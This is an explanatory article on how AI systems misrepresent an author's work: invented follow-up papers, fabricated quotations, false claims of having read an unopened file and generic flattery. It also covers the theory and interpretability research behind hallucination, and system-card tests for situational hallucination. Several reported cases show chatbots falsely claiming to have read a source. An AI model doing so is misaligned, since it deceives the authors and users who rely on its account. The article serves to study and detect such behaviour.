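# How AI systems misrepresent an author's work to that author, and how this can be detected

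## What fabricated engagement with a source is

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can produce a convincing summary, review or compliment about a piece of writing they do not have. Fabricated engagement is text written as if it were based on reading a particular source, although its claims about that source are invented or guessed. The source's author is often the person best placed to notice. An author-reader is a person who reads an AI system's text about their own work, as the essayist Amanda Guinzburg did in *Diabolus Ex Machina* (2025) when ChatGPT quoted lines that her essays do not contain.

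Fabricated engagement overlaps with hallucination, the broader and better-known term for a fluent, confident statement by a model that is false or has no support in its source. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict a text in the model's input, from extrinsic ones, which conflict with the training data or with reality. Unlike hallucination, fabricated engagement is defined by where a statement came from rather than by the statement itself, so even a correct guess about an unread paper counts.

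### Memory, a retrieved copy, or neither

During training, a model adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. When a work appears in that text many times, as *Hamlet* does, the parameters retain enough of it for the model to restate it later, which is what people mean by a model's memory. They may retain almost nothing of a specialist paper that six people have cited.

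The alternative is retrieval, in which a program fetches the document and adds its text to the model's input before the model answers. Retrieval reduces invention but doesn't eliminate it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models with real web search results still made up 3–13% of the web addresses they cited.

A model that has neither a usable memory of an article nor a copy of it can still produce an answer. It predicts likely words as before, but from the title, the author's field and the way such articles usually go. The prose is just as fluent, because fluency comes from next-word prediction, which works the same way whether or not the model has the facts.

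In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much a model's output reveals about its origin. They gave nine open models short Wikipedia passages, some old enough to be in the training data and some too recent, and looked for a way to tell the two groups apart. Methods based on how predictable each passage's words were scored between 0.55 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier that compared the models' internal states with and without the passage scored between 0.71 and 0.95, and adding measurements of the output text improved it by almost nothing. So the models' internal states differ in a way that a reader of the output cannot see, although the two groups of passages also differ in date, which may account for part of the signal. Yu and colleagues stress that the method cannot tell which source produced any one sentence.

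One could ask the model whether it used the document. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) examines what determines the reply. Four models were given a one-sentence document, answered a factual question, and then had to label the source of the answer as either the document or their own knowledge. Deleting or replacing the document after the answer never changed the label. Copying in the stored internal state from a second run, with the same question and answer but a different kind of document, changed the label in every run that qualified for the test. The reply therefore depends on a trace of the earlier computation rather than on rereading the document.

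In this very simple setting, the labels were mostly right. In all but one condition, at least 92% of runs gave both the expected answer and the expected label. In the remaining condition, one model did so in about 81% of runs. It is an open question whether this holds for a forty-page paper or a link that failed to open, and Afendulev and colleagues do not claim that such replies are accurate in general.

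When a model has little information, a better answer involves calibration and abstention. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 70% confidence, about seventy are correct. Abstention means stating that it does not know or has not read something instead of guessing. Training can discourage abstention because, as *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, it may penalise "I don't know".

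In ordinary prose, readers can judge confidence only from the wording, which may not vary at all. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) records a working session from September 2026 in which Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, discussed a paper with its author. The tables of results were accurate, but three claims about the study's design and materials had no basis and came in the same tone. The relevant files were available throughout, so access to a document does not show that an answer came from it.

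### Five forms in one message

Take an invented researcher, Dr Ilves, who has published a single paper. It came out in 2019 under the title "Late Buses and Missed Appointments", and six other papers cite it. "Late" here means late in the evening. Ilves compared a rural clinic's attendance records for the year before and the year after the local company cut its evening services. Missed appointments did not rise overall. They rose among patients over seventy, but there were only 58 of those, and the paper warns against basing policy on them. One morning Ilves receives this message:

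> I just finished the PDF on your university page. Your finding that delayed buses cause patients to miss appointments deserves to be far better known. I keep coming back to your line "a timetable is a kind of triage". It also leads into your 2021 follow-up, "Rural Transit and the Unseen Patient". Few scholars have written about transport and health with such care for the people who wait.

Each sentence is a different form of fabricated engagement, and each needs a different check.

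The 2021 follow-up does not exist. Ilves knows this without looking anything up, but anyone else has to search the catalogues, and an empty search is not conclusive because catalogues have gaps. Invented works also tend to be plausible. Ben Williamson, an education researcher at Edinburgh, found several papers citing an article that Williamson never wrote. An analysis summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* traced the false citation to a recombination of real authors, journals, dates and keywords.

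Counts of "hallucinated citations" usually include more than nonexistent works. *CiteAudit* (2026) applies the label whenever no authoritative record matches all the essential details of a reference, so a real paper with the wrong year can qualify. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), 6.0% of the hallucinated citations that models produced were fabrications, 58.3% were probably real works, and 31% were near misses. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports an analysis of 100 hallucinated citations in papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which 66% were total fabrications. These results do not contradict each other, because the first describes raw model output, the second describes errors that survived into published papers, and the categories differ. Both figures are shares of hallucinated citations, so neither measures how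 often models invent papers.

The line about triage is an invented quotation attributed to a real work. Anyone with a copy of the paper can confirm this in seconds with a text search. In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published invented quotations attributed to a blog post by the engineer Scott Shambaugh. Its editor's note, which TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* cites, called them "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool".

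In a worse variant, the quotation is genuine but comes from the wrong paper. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant built on language models, explains how this happens. Suppose such an assistant can request a document only by its DOI, the code that identifies a publication. When the model lacks the right DOI, it makes up a plausible one. If that DOI belongs to another paper, the system fetches that paper and quotes it accurately. A search of the fetched file then confirms every word, and only checking the title page reveals the error.

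The sentence about delayed buses credits a real paper with a claim it does not make. It uses "late" to mean "delayed", a mistake a person could make after seeing only the title, and reports an effect the paper did not find. Searching the paper for "buses" and "appointments" would not reveal the error, because both words appear often, so someone has to read the results. This is still a source-grounded claim, meaning one that a reader can check against the text, but the check takes longer and requires some understanding of the study.

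A claim can misrepresent a source and still be true about the world. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study of summaries that silently override their source, gives the example of a document asserting that 2+2=5 and a summary reporting that a study confirmed 2+2=4. The summary misreports the document, even though its arithmetic is correct. A faithful summary would report that the document says 2+2=5 and separately note that this is wrong.

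A trustworthy reference list also does little to address this form of fabrication. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes a design in which the model writes only an identifier, and ordinary software checks that it matches a retrieved document before filling in the full reference. This nearly eliminates references to nonexistent works, but the model can still attach a false statement to a real one.

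The follow-up, the quotation and the finding are all misattributions, because each assigns to a named person a work, a quotation or a claim that is not theirs. The opening sentence of the message is a different kind of falsehood, a claim to have read a file that the model could not open because the link on the university page has been dead since Ilves changed jobs. The evidence for this is the state of the link, a paywall or the server's log of visits, not anything in the 2019 paper.

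*When The Oracle Lies* describes a newsletter writer who gave ChatGPT a link to their essay, which sat behind an intermediate page. The chatbot analysed a film with the same title, apologised, said it had now read the real essay, and described the writer's grief for a brother who never existed. Once the writer pasted in the text, the summary was roughly right. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old, so the episode shows what fabricated engagement looks like but not how often current systems do it.

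"I couldn't read it" would have been an abstention, though even that can be too vague. *MuninAI* distinguishes five cases: the system read the document but did not find the answer, it located the document but could not parse it, the reference matched several documents, the document was outside the permitted collection, or the system could not obtain it at all. An author would want to respond differently to each.

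The remaining example, the compliment about care for the people who wait, is praise assembled from a title, blurb or abstract. This form is the hardest to expose because it contains nothing false. A useful test is whether the sentence would fit any other paper on buses and clinics, as this one would. Added details are not always evidence of reading, since they may come from publicity material. A writer interviewed in Indie Author Magazine's *Red Flags in Your DMs* had received emails that mentioned character names and other things that might be in the book's description. A detail that appears only inside the work, such as the 58 patients over seventy, would be convincing evidence.

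### Where the author stands

Ilves encounters such text as the addressee of a letter. An author can also encounter it as the user in a conversation or as a reader of published text about their work. The author's position determines what they can find out and what they can do about it.

A user knows what they supplied, so they can ask a follow-up question, paste in the full text and compare the answers. When Richard Murphy asked ChatGPT for references to articles on his blog, Tax Research UK, it produced invented titles and dead links. Murphy could challenge these immediately, and Naked Capitalism's *Richard Murphy Gets ChatGPT to Describe How It Inherently Makes Shit Up* (2025) reprints the resulting admission.

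Someone who receives a letter or a review has only the text and cannot see whether a model wrote it or what the model had to work with. A sender may be counting on that. Writer Beware's *Return of the Nigerian Prince Redux* (2025) describes AI-written emails that make it seem that the sender has read the book, in order to sell marketing services for a few hundred dollars. In Air Mail's *The Spammer Becomes the Spammee*, the novelist Kate Greathead's husband recalls that the letters of this kind she received touched only vaguely on her novel, but that one still fooled the publisher.

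Authors usually discover a published misrepresentation of their work after other people have read it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh recognised at once that the quotations were invented but could only guess at the cause, perhaps that his blog blocks AI tools. Authors also cannot assume that a machine is to blame. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, written before AI chatbots were common, Harzing (2017) described nearly 400 articles that cited a paper a publisher had made up to illustrate its reference format.

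Authors cannot always tell whether they wrote something. InsideHook's *ChatGPT Has Been Making Up Fake Articles by “The Guardian”* describes how someone asked a Guardian journalist about an article that the journalist could not remember writing, on a subject they had covered before. Only a search established that the article had never existed. Ilves has just one paper, so would not have this problem.

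### Misreading and disagreement

An account of a source can be wrong without being a fabrication. Suppose a reviewer of Ilves's paper writes that missed appointments rose after the evening buses stopped. That is false of the clinic as a whole, but the paper does report a rise among patients over seventy, and the reviewer has evidently applied that finding to all patients. The author can usually point to the passage behind a misreading, but no passage in the paper leads to the line about triage.

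Honesty separates a person who misreads a source from one who fabricates engagement with it, but this distinction does not transfer well to models. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, argues that AI hallucinations differ from human misinformation because the system has no intent and no awareness of what it knows. Marcus, in *LLMs*, makes the same point about Guinzburg's conversation, saying that a language model does not really lie, though it confabulates constantly. For a model, the difference between misreading and fabrication is whether its words came from the document, and it is often impossible to tell from the output alone. A person who uses a model to write flattering letters can still be dishonest.

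Disputed interpretation is also different from fabrication. In *ChatGPT may be polite, but it’s not cooperating with you*, the journalist and novelist Vauhini Vara objected to headlines saying that ChatGPT had helped to write the book *Searches*. Vara had included conversations with ChatGPT in the book as critique, not collaboration. Both sides can cite those conversations, and Vara's authorship does not settle how others should read them. Authors also have a motive to call an unwelcome reading an invention. Their complaint is much stronger when a third party can check it, as with a quotation that appears nowhere in the text.

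## Theory and studies of model internals: why a familiar name yields invented work

A model that has never seen Dr Ilves's paper could answer every question about it with "I don't know", but models often invent an answer instead. Two lines of research help to explain why. Computer scientists have proved that training a model to imitate text leads it to produce some false statements, even when every sentence in the text is true. Researchers who study model internals have found a signal that responds to familiar names and suppresses the refusal that an unfamiliar name triggers. If both are right, models are most likely to invent publications for people whose names appear often in the training data but whose work does not.

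### From judging statements to generating them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares writing with a task that looks easier, judging whether a plausible statement is true or false. Each statement is equally likely to be a true one from the training text or a falsehood picked at random. Any language model can be used for this task, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are |E| plausible falsehoods, a statement is classed as true when its probability is above 1/|E| and as false otherwise.

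The central result links the model's score on this exam to the errors it makes when it writes:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in the exam) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of plausible true statements, which is usually tiny compared with the number of falsehoods. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. For all the statements whose probability is above the threshold, δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives them and their total probability in the source of the training text.

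The proof considers two ways a model can fail the exam. It can give a falsehood a probability above the threshold, in which case it will sometimes write that falsehood. It can also give a true statement too little probability. Since probabilities add up to one, the missing probability must go to other statements. If δ is small, little of it can go to statements above the threshold, so most of it goes to falsehoods. The factor of 2 appears because each type of statement makes up half of the exam.

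Suppose someone asks how many patients over seventy were in Ilves's study. The answer is 58, but any number from 1 to 500 would be plausible, which leaves 499 wrong answers. A model that has never seen the figure and has no reason to prefer one number gives each a probability of 1/500. This is just below the threshold of 1/499, so the model marks every number as false. Its error rate is 50%, because it misclassifies the true half of the exam. No statement passes the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula then gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/499, or about 99.8%, which matches the error rate of a model that picks evenly among 500 numbers and is wrong 499 times in 500.

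A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it imitates the training text poorly, because papers in that text report their findings. Its δ would be close to 1, and the formula would then permit an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the popular claim that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could respond "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate.

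Ordinary training pushes a model away from that solution. Kalai and colleagues show that when δ is not zero, simply scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions of the training text. Training favors such improvements, so it tends to make δ small. OpenAI's published measurements of GPT-4 fit this account, since the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning.

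### Facts that appear only once

The formula becomes more useful with an estimate of how many facts are in the same position as the 58 patients. Alan Turing found a way to estimate the facts missing from a sample by using those that appear exactly once. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

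Kalai and colleagues apply this idea to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples, N. For a base model, meaning one that has only learned to imitate text, they prove that with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

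In this version, |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to the question that has the fewest. In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

To apply this to papers like Ilves's, suppose that the training data contain 100 million examples about the sizes of patient groups, and that 20 million of these answer a question that appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is 0.20. With 499 wrong answers per question, the second term is 0.004, and the third is about 0.015. If δ is 0.01, the model must be wrong at least 17% of the time. With a million examples and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 0.118 and the minimum error rate falls to about 7%. With ten thousand examples, the formula gives a negative number, which places no limit on how low the error rate can be.

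The bound uses singletons, the facts that appear once in the training data, only to estimate how many facts are missing from that data. A model could therefore memorise every singleton and still err at this rate. The bound is also an average over many questions, so it does not give the probability of an error about a particular paper.

Facts from the same paper can differ in how often they appear in the training data. The title of Ilves's paper appears in the paper itself and in the reference lists of the six papers that cite it. The figure of 58 may appear only in the paper, which would make it a singleton, or nowhere in the training data if the paper is behind a paywall. A model could therefore learn the title but not the number.

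The main finding is a different case because it is not arbitrary. From the title alone, most people would guess that missed appointments rose after the evening buses stopped. They did not rise overall, so a model that has learned how such studies usually turn out will tend to give the wrong answer with some confidence. The singleton bound does not cover such cases, but the more general link between the exam and writing does.

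### The title of Kalai's dissertation

On 9 May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

| Source of the answer | Title | University and year |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
| DeepSeek (R1) | "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" | Harvard, 2005 |
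| Llama 4 Scout | "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" | MIT, 2007 |
| The actual dissertation | "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" | Carnegie Mellon, 2001 |

All three titles and all three years were wrong, and only ChatGPT named the right university. But every title would suit a computer scientist who works on learning algorithms, and ChatGPT's title shares the terms "online" and "machine learning" with the real one. We would expect this if the models had linked the name to a field of research but not to the title of a particular document in that field.

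This evidence is thin because it comes from one question about one person, with one answer printed for each model, and all of the models are now old. The question also did not offer the option of not answering. In a companion example that did, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

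The theorem does not directly explain these replies, because it concerns base models, and chatbots go through further training that can teach them to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring rules that reward guessing discourage abstaining. They also consider web search only a partial remedy, since a model must still decide how to respond when the search finds nothing useful.

### Why giving up calibration is not enough

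If faithfully imitating the training text produces falsehoods, a less faithful model might avoid them. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine this possibility using an earlier, simpler framework that Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024. In that framework, the training text is a collection of true statements, and a model "innovates" if it gives a nonzero probability to any statement outside that collection.

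A model that never innovates cannot hallucinate, since it only repeats true statements. Das and Srivastava prove that a model that does innovate hallucinates with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|, where K is the maximum number of true statements and |U| is the number of statements absent from the training text. This lower bound is close to 1 when |U| is much larger than K.

If an innovating model spreads its probability over many new statements, most of it falls on false ones, because true statements are rare. If the model concentrates its probability on one new statement, it has no basis for choosing a true one. When there are at least a thousand unseen statements for every true one, the theorem implies a 95% chance that at least 98% of the probability the model places on new statements falls on false ones. This argument does not depend on calibration, and collecting more text does not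 help as long as the model continues to innovate.

This result depends on strong assumptions: every training statement is true, the model writes without a prompt, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The last assumption does not describe academic papers well. Ilves's title, for example, makes a result about clinic attendance more likely than one about an unrelated subject. Das and Srivastava can relax this assumption somewhat, but their bounds then become weaker. Their framework also does not account for meaning. It defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could have produced, so an accurate paraphrase that would never occur in that source counts as a hallucination.

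Das and Srivastava tested the idea on very simple models that predict each word from the previous one to six words, using 2,350 short customer reviews. The share of new sentences closely tracked the share that human and AI judges did not accept as reviews. But failing to sound like a review is very different from misreporting a paper, and they leave open whether the relationship holds for modern language models. They add that feedback on a model's output might reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

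In a rival theory, the cause is limited storage rather than missing data. According to *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026), a model has too few parameters to keep every specific fact, so it must compress its training data and lose some detail. If so, a model could misrepresent Ilves's paper even if the paper had been in its training data. The theory is also meant to explain why models that are free to abstain still produce confident falsehoods.

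None of these theorems yields an error rate for ChatGPT or Claude. Companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot count the singletons in it, and the theorems leave out much of what companies do to turn a base model into a product. The theorems also treat all missing facts alike, so they cannot explain why the same chatbot answers "I don't know" about one researcher and invents a paper for another. Explaining that requires studying the model's internals.

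### A signal for familiar names

A model turns each word or part of a word it processes into a long list of numbers. These lists are hard to interpret directly, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a combination of a few patterns from a catalogue of thousands. Many of these patterns, called features or latents, correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone.

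Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method to look for a known-entity signal, meaning internal activity that marks a name as familiar and makes a model more likely to answer. They asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the rest.

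The researchers then recorded which features were active at the last part of each name. They scored each feature by how often it was active on known names minus how often it was active on unknown ones. To find features that worked across all four types of entity, they ranked them by their worst score on any type. The best ones were in the middle layers of the network. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine", and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers found similar features in Meta's Llama 3.1.

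To find out whether these signals affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the chat version of the smaller Gemma model responded to 100 questions about unknown entities. The unmodified model refused some of the questions, and amplifying the unknown-entity signal made it refuse almost all of them. When they altered the model's weights so that it could no longer produce this signal, refusals dropped sharply. Amplifying the known-entity signal reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent an answer about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, after the unmodified model had declined to answer. In another example, amplifying the unknown-entity signal made the model refuse to answer a question about a famous player.

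Certain parts of the network, called attention heads, retrieve facts associated with a name that appeared earlier in the text. Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads attend less to unknown names, and that amplifying the unknown-entity signal reduces their attention even to famous ones. The signal therefore seems to affect the recall of facts as well as whether the model refuses to answer.

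The features came from the base model, yet they controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that later training reused a distinction the model had already learned. But the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. The experimenters also had to make changes about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point.

The more serious limitation for authors is that the study labeled a name "known" when the model answered correctly, so a familiar name and accurate knowledge went together by design. A person whose name is familiar but whose work is obscure might well be among the cases the study dropped.

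### Karpathy and Batson

That kind of person appears in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by researchers at Anthropic. They built a more readable approximation of the model and used it to trace which features strengthen or weaken others as the model produces an answer. They then changed those features in the real model to test whether it behaved as they expected from the trace.

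The first trace concerned Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. When asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model responded with an apology that it could not find a record of such a person. Without the chat format, it completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In the trace, the apology appeared to come from a group of "can't answer" features. These seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question, and a second group, which responds to unfamiliar names, strengthens them.

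The chat model refuses by default and can answer only when something suppresses that refusal. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed it, and the model replied "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues then artificially activated these features for the question about Batkin. The model named a sport, apparently at random, and sometimes chose chess.

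When asked to name an academic paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, the model offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

Karpathy's name activated several of the features that suppressed the refusal for Michael Jordan, though more weakly. Recognising the name was apparently enough to suppress "can't answer", even though the model could not supply a correct title. Once it began to answer, a famous deep-learning paper was a sensible guess for a famous deep-learning researcher. Batson's name activated none of the known-answer features, so the model refused by default.

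Experiments on both questions supported this explanation. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features for Batson, the model hallucinated, and the effect grew with the strength of the activation. When they suppressed the corresponding features for Karpathy, the refusal features became more active, and the model eventually declined to answer.

This is the clearest account so far of how a familiar name can lead to a misattribution, but it is based on two names in one model from 2024. As in the work of Ferrando and colleagues, the changes had to be large compared with normal activity, and some did not work as expected. For example, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism, and report that their tools gave a satisfying explanation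 for about a quarter of the prompts they tried and that the cases they published are from that successful group.

The study also used short questions, so it does not show whether the same default refusal would operate when a model is asked to write an admiring letter to Ilves.

### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

The Karpathy example suggests that recognising a name and knowing facts about its owner are separate abilities. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured both in four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models. It tested names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians, using 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real names and 42 invented names in each category.

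Brzezinka used the models' internal activity before they began to answer to tell famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, with scores between 0.95 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. Famous names were just as easy to tell from obscure real ones, so the signal was not merely a reaction to odd-looking names. Scores were close to the maximum even for the smallest model.

Accuracy was far lower and depended heavily on model size. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each of the 42 famous athletes and counted the athletes for whom all five were correct. From the smallest model to the largest, the counts were 0, 2, 10 and 19. Allowing omissions and unfinished sentences raised the counts to 6, 16, 24 and 33. The small models usually identified the athlete correctly and then made up achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. This error closely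 resembles crediting a real researcher with a paper that doesn't exist.

The Bielik models also almost never declined to answer. Their 2,520 answers, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented athletes, included two refusals and one hedged reply. So a model can have a clear internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and not use it. Developers probably have to train a model to refuse by default, as Lindsey and colleagues found Claude does, and not all developers do so to the same degree.

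A signal for whether an answer will be right is harder to find. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that separated correct answers from errors with a score of 0.73. Brzezinka's best detector reached 0.93 in the largest Bielik model, but results were inconsistent across models, and Brzezinka treats that figure as only suggestive.

Another way to study the gap is to examine what a name activates inside a model as it prepares its answer. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) took pairs of nearly identical prompts, subtracted the model's internal state for one from its state for the other, and translated the difference into words. In one pair, the first prompt began a sentence about what Nikola Tesla invented, and the second did the same for the fictional Ludvig von Vogelkirche. The small model Phi-2 completed both confidently, crediting Vogelkirche with the first practical electric motor.

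Internally, Tesla's side of the comparison produced words such as "alternating" and "electric", while Vogelkirche's produced only pieces of the name, such as "Vog" and "von". Comparing Marie Curie with an invented counterpart gave the same result, as did further pairs in which the real and fictional names had the same length.

The model's uncertainty about its next word was a less reliable guide. On Tuomi's measure, Phi-2's uncertainty was 2.14 for the height of Mount Cook, which it correctly gave as 3,724 metres, and only slightly higher, at 2.36, for the height of the fictional Mount Silverhorn, which it gave as about 2,800 metres. But Tuomi chose the pairs by hand, and a fact may be present in the model even if it does not appear in the translated words. Tuomi also compared real names with fictional ones. A real name like Karpathy's would presumably bring up many true associations, none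 of them the title of a paper, so this method might not reveal the problem.

### Some questions make guessing easier

Whether a model answers also depends on what the question asks for. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions that ask for one fact about a subject, such as a landmark's country or a company's chief executive. The model represents each subject as a list of numbers. For some relations between subject and answer, multiplying that list by a fixed matrix and adding a fixed list gives something close to the model's representation of the right answer, for almost any subject. Relations that fit such a rule well are called "linear".

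Such a rule also produces an output for a subject that does not exist. Lu and colleagues asked four models with seven or eight billion parameters about invented subjects, using 200 for each of 15 relations. Since no true answer existed, they counted any specific answer as a hallucination. For example, one model placed the imaginary Tedoso Hall in the United States. The more linear the relation, the more often the models hallucinated instead of refusing, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. The relation between landmarks and countries had a linearity score of 0.94, compared with 0.62 for companies and their chief executives.

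When the models were asked about real subjects and got a highly linear relation wrong, they tended to give an answer of the right type, such as a real but incorrect country. For less linear relations, they more often made up a name that belongs to nobody.

The relation between researchers and the titles of their papers is unlikely to be very linear, because titles follow no general rule. If so, a model should guess more readily when asked about Ilves's field or country than when asked for titles, but if it does give a title, it is more likely to have made it up. This is an extrapolation, and Lu and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational and does not show that linearity causes hallucination. Relations also differ in other ways, such as the number of plausible answers, and the study's controls do not fully separate these factors.

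### Who is most at risk

Suppose Ilves starts presenting a popular radio programme about public transport. Thousands of articles now mention the name, but the 2019 paper still has only six citations. Together, the theory and the Karpathy example predict that a model would become more likely to invent a paper by Ilves.

This is because a model invents work only when it answers and the answer is wrong. A familiar name makes it more likely to answer, and obscure work makes the answer more likely to be wrong. Suppose a chatbot attempts 90% of questions about papers by people with familiar names and 20% of those about strangers, and 95% of its answers about obscure papers are wrong. It would then invent something in about 86% of questions about the radio presenter, but in only 19% of those about the unknown Ilves. For a scientist whose papers are as famous as their name, the rate would be 9% if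 10% of the answers were wrong.

These figures are made up, but they show that the radio presenter is worse off only if the model's willingness to answer depends on the name and not on the work. With a model that almost never refuses, as in the Bielik study, both versions of Ilves would face a rate of about 95%. A model that answered only when it could recall a particular paper would protect both.

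No published study appears to have tested this prediction directly. The closest is *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026), which gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who had written them. The papers came from eight fields and ranged from uncited to very highly cited. The error rate was the share of names in the combined real and generated author lists that appeared on only one of them. It was over 98% for rarely cited papers and under 37% for highly cited ones.

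The pattern held for all three models and in every field, which is good evidence that obscure work leads to wrong answers. Ilves's paper is typical in its obscurity. The median paper had seven citations in the collection of 1.92 million papers from which Zhong and colleagues drew their sample.

They also tried a multiple-choice version and concluded that most failures on obscure papers occurred because the models couldn't recall facts they had stored. This counts against explanations that rely only on missing data, and fits better with the idea that models store many facts too weakly to recall them without a cue.

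The study tests the prediction in reverse, though, because it gave models a title and asked for the authors, rather than giving them a name and asking for the work. It also does not separate the author's fame from the paper's. The instructions asked for only a list of names, which gave the models little opportunity to abstain. The results therefore show much about how often answers are wrong but almost nothing about whether a familiar name makes a model more willing to answer. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on nonexistent concepts, reports that models treat these concepts much as they treat rare ones, but this finding concerns unfamiliar subjects rather than familiar subjects with unfamiliar work.

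*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports that when invented references in published papers name real researchers, those researchers tend to be prominent. They had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than researchers named in genuine references from the same month and field. Genuine references already reflect the general tendency to cite famous people more often, so that tendency alone doesn't explain the difference. The result is consistent with models being more likely to attribute invented work to familiar names. But highly cited people usually have well-known papers too, so the result cannot show whether the risk is even greater for a famous name attached to little-known work, like the radio presenter's.

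## Controlled tests of what models say about a source

In a controlled test, the experimenter chooses what information the model receives. They can mention a file without attaching it, ask about something that has never existed, or supply a real paper and compare the model's description with the text. This control lets them rule out misreading when the model describes a missing file, and a lack of information when it exaggerates a paper it was given.

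### A file that is not there

Ilves's letter claimed that the sender had read a PDF behind a dead link. AI companies test for this kind of claim and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 included such tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 divides hallucinations into two kinds. Factual hallucinations are errors about the world, such as an invented citation, while situational hallucinations are errors about the model's own circumstances, such as responding to an attachment nobody provided. In Ilves's letter, the 2021 follow-up is a factual hallucination and the claim to have read the PDF is a situational one. Situational errors should be easier to prevent, because detecting a missing PDF requires no knowledge of rural transport.

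Anthropic measures situational errors with two sets of 500 prompts. Prompts in the first set refer to something missing: an attachment the user didn't include, a template slot left unfilled, or an earlier conversation that never took place. The model should ask for what is missing. Prompts in the second set ask the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but give it no tool to do so. A response fails if it makes up the output and leads the user to believe that a tool ran.

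Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, passed 84.8% of the unavailable-tool prompts, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its system card. On the missing-material prompts, it passed 93.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 91.8%. At those rates, a model would carry on as if it had the missing material in roughly one case in twelve to sixteen. The prompts are artificial, so these rates are not estimates for everyday use. The unavailable-tool prompts are also deliberately hard, because Anthropic built them from prompts on which Claude Opus 4.6 had hallucinated.

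OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an even simpler test. OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally require a web search, but no working search tool, and counts how often the model's final message fails to mention that it couldn't search. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. The ratio alone doesn't show how common the failure is, since it could mean 50% against 5% or 1% against 0.1%. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions that its products use to discourage such behaviour, so ChatGPT users may see fewer failures.

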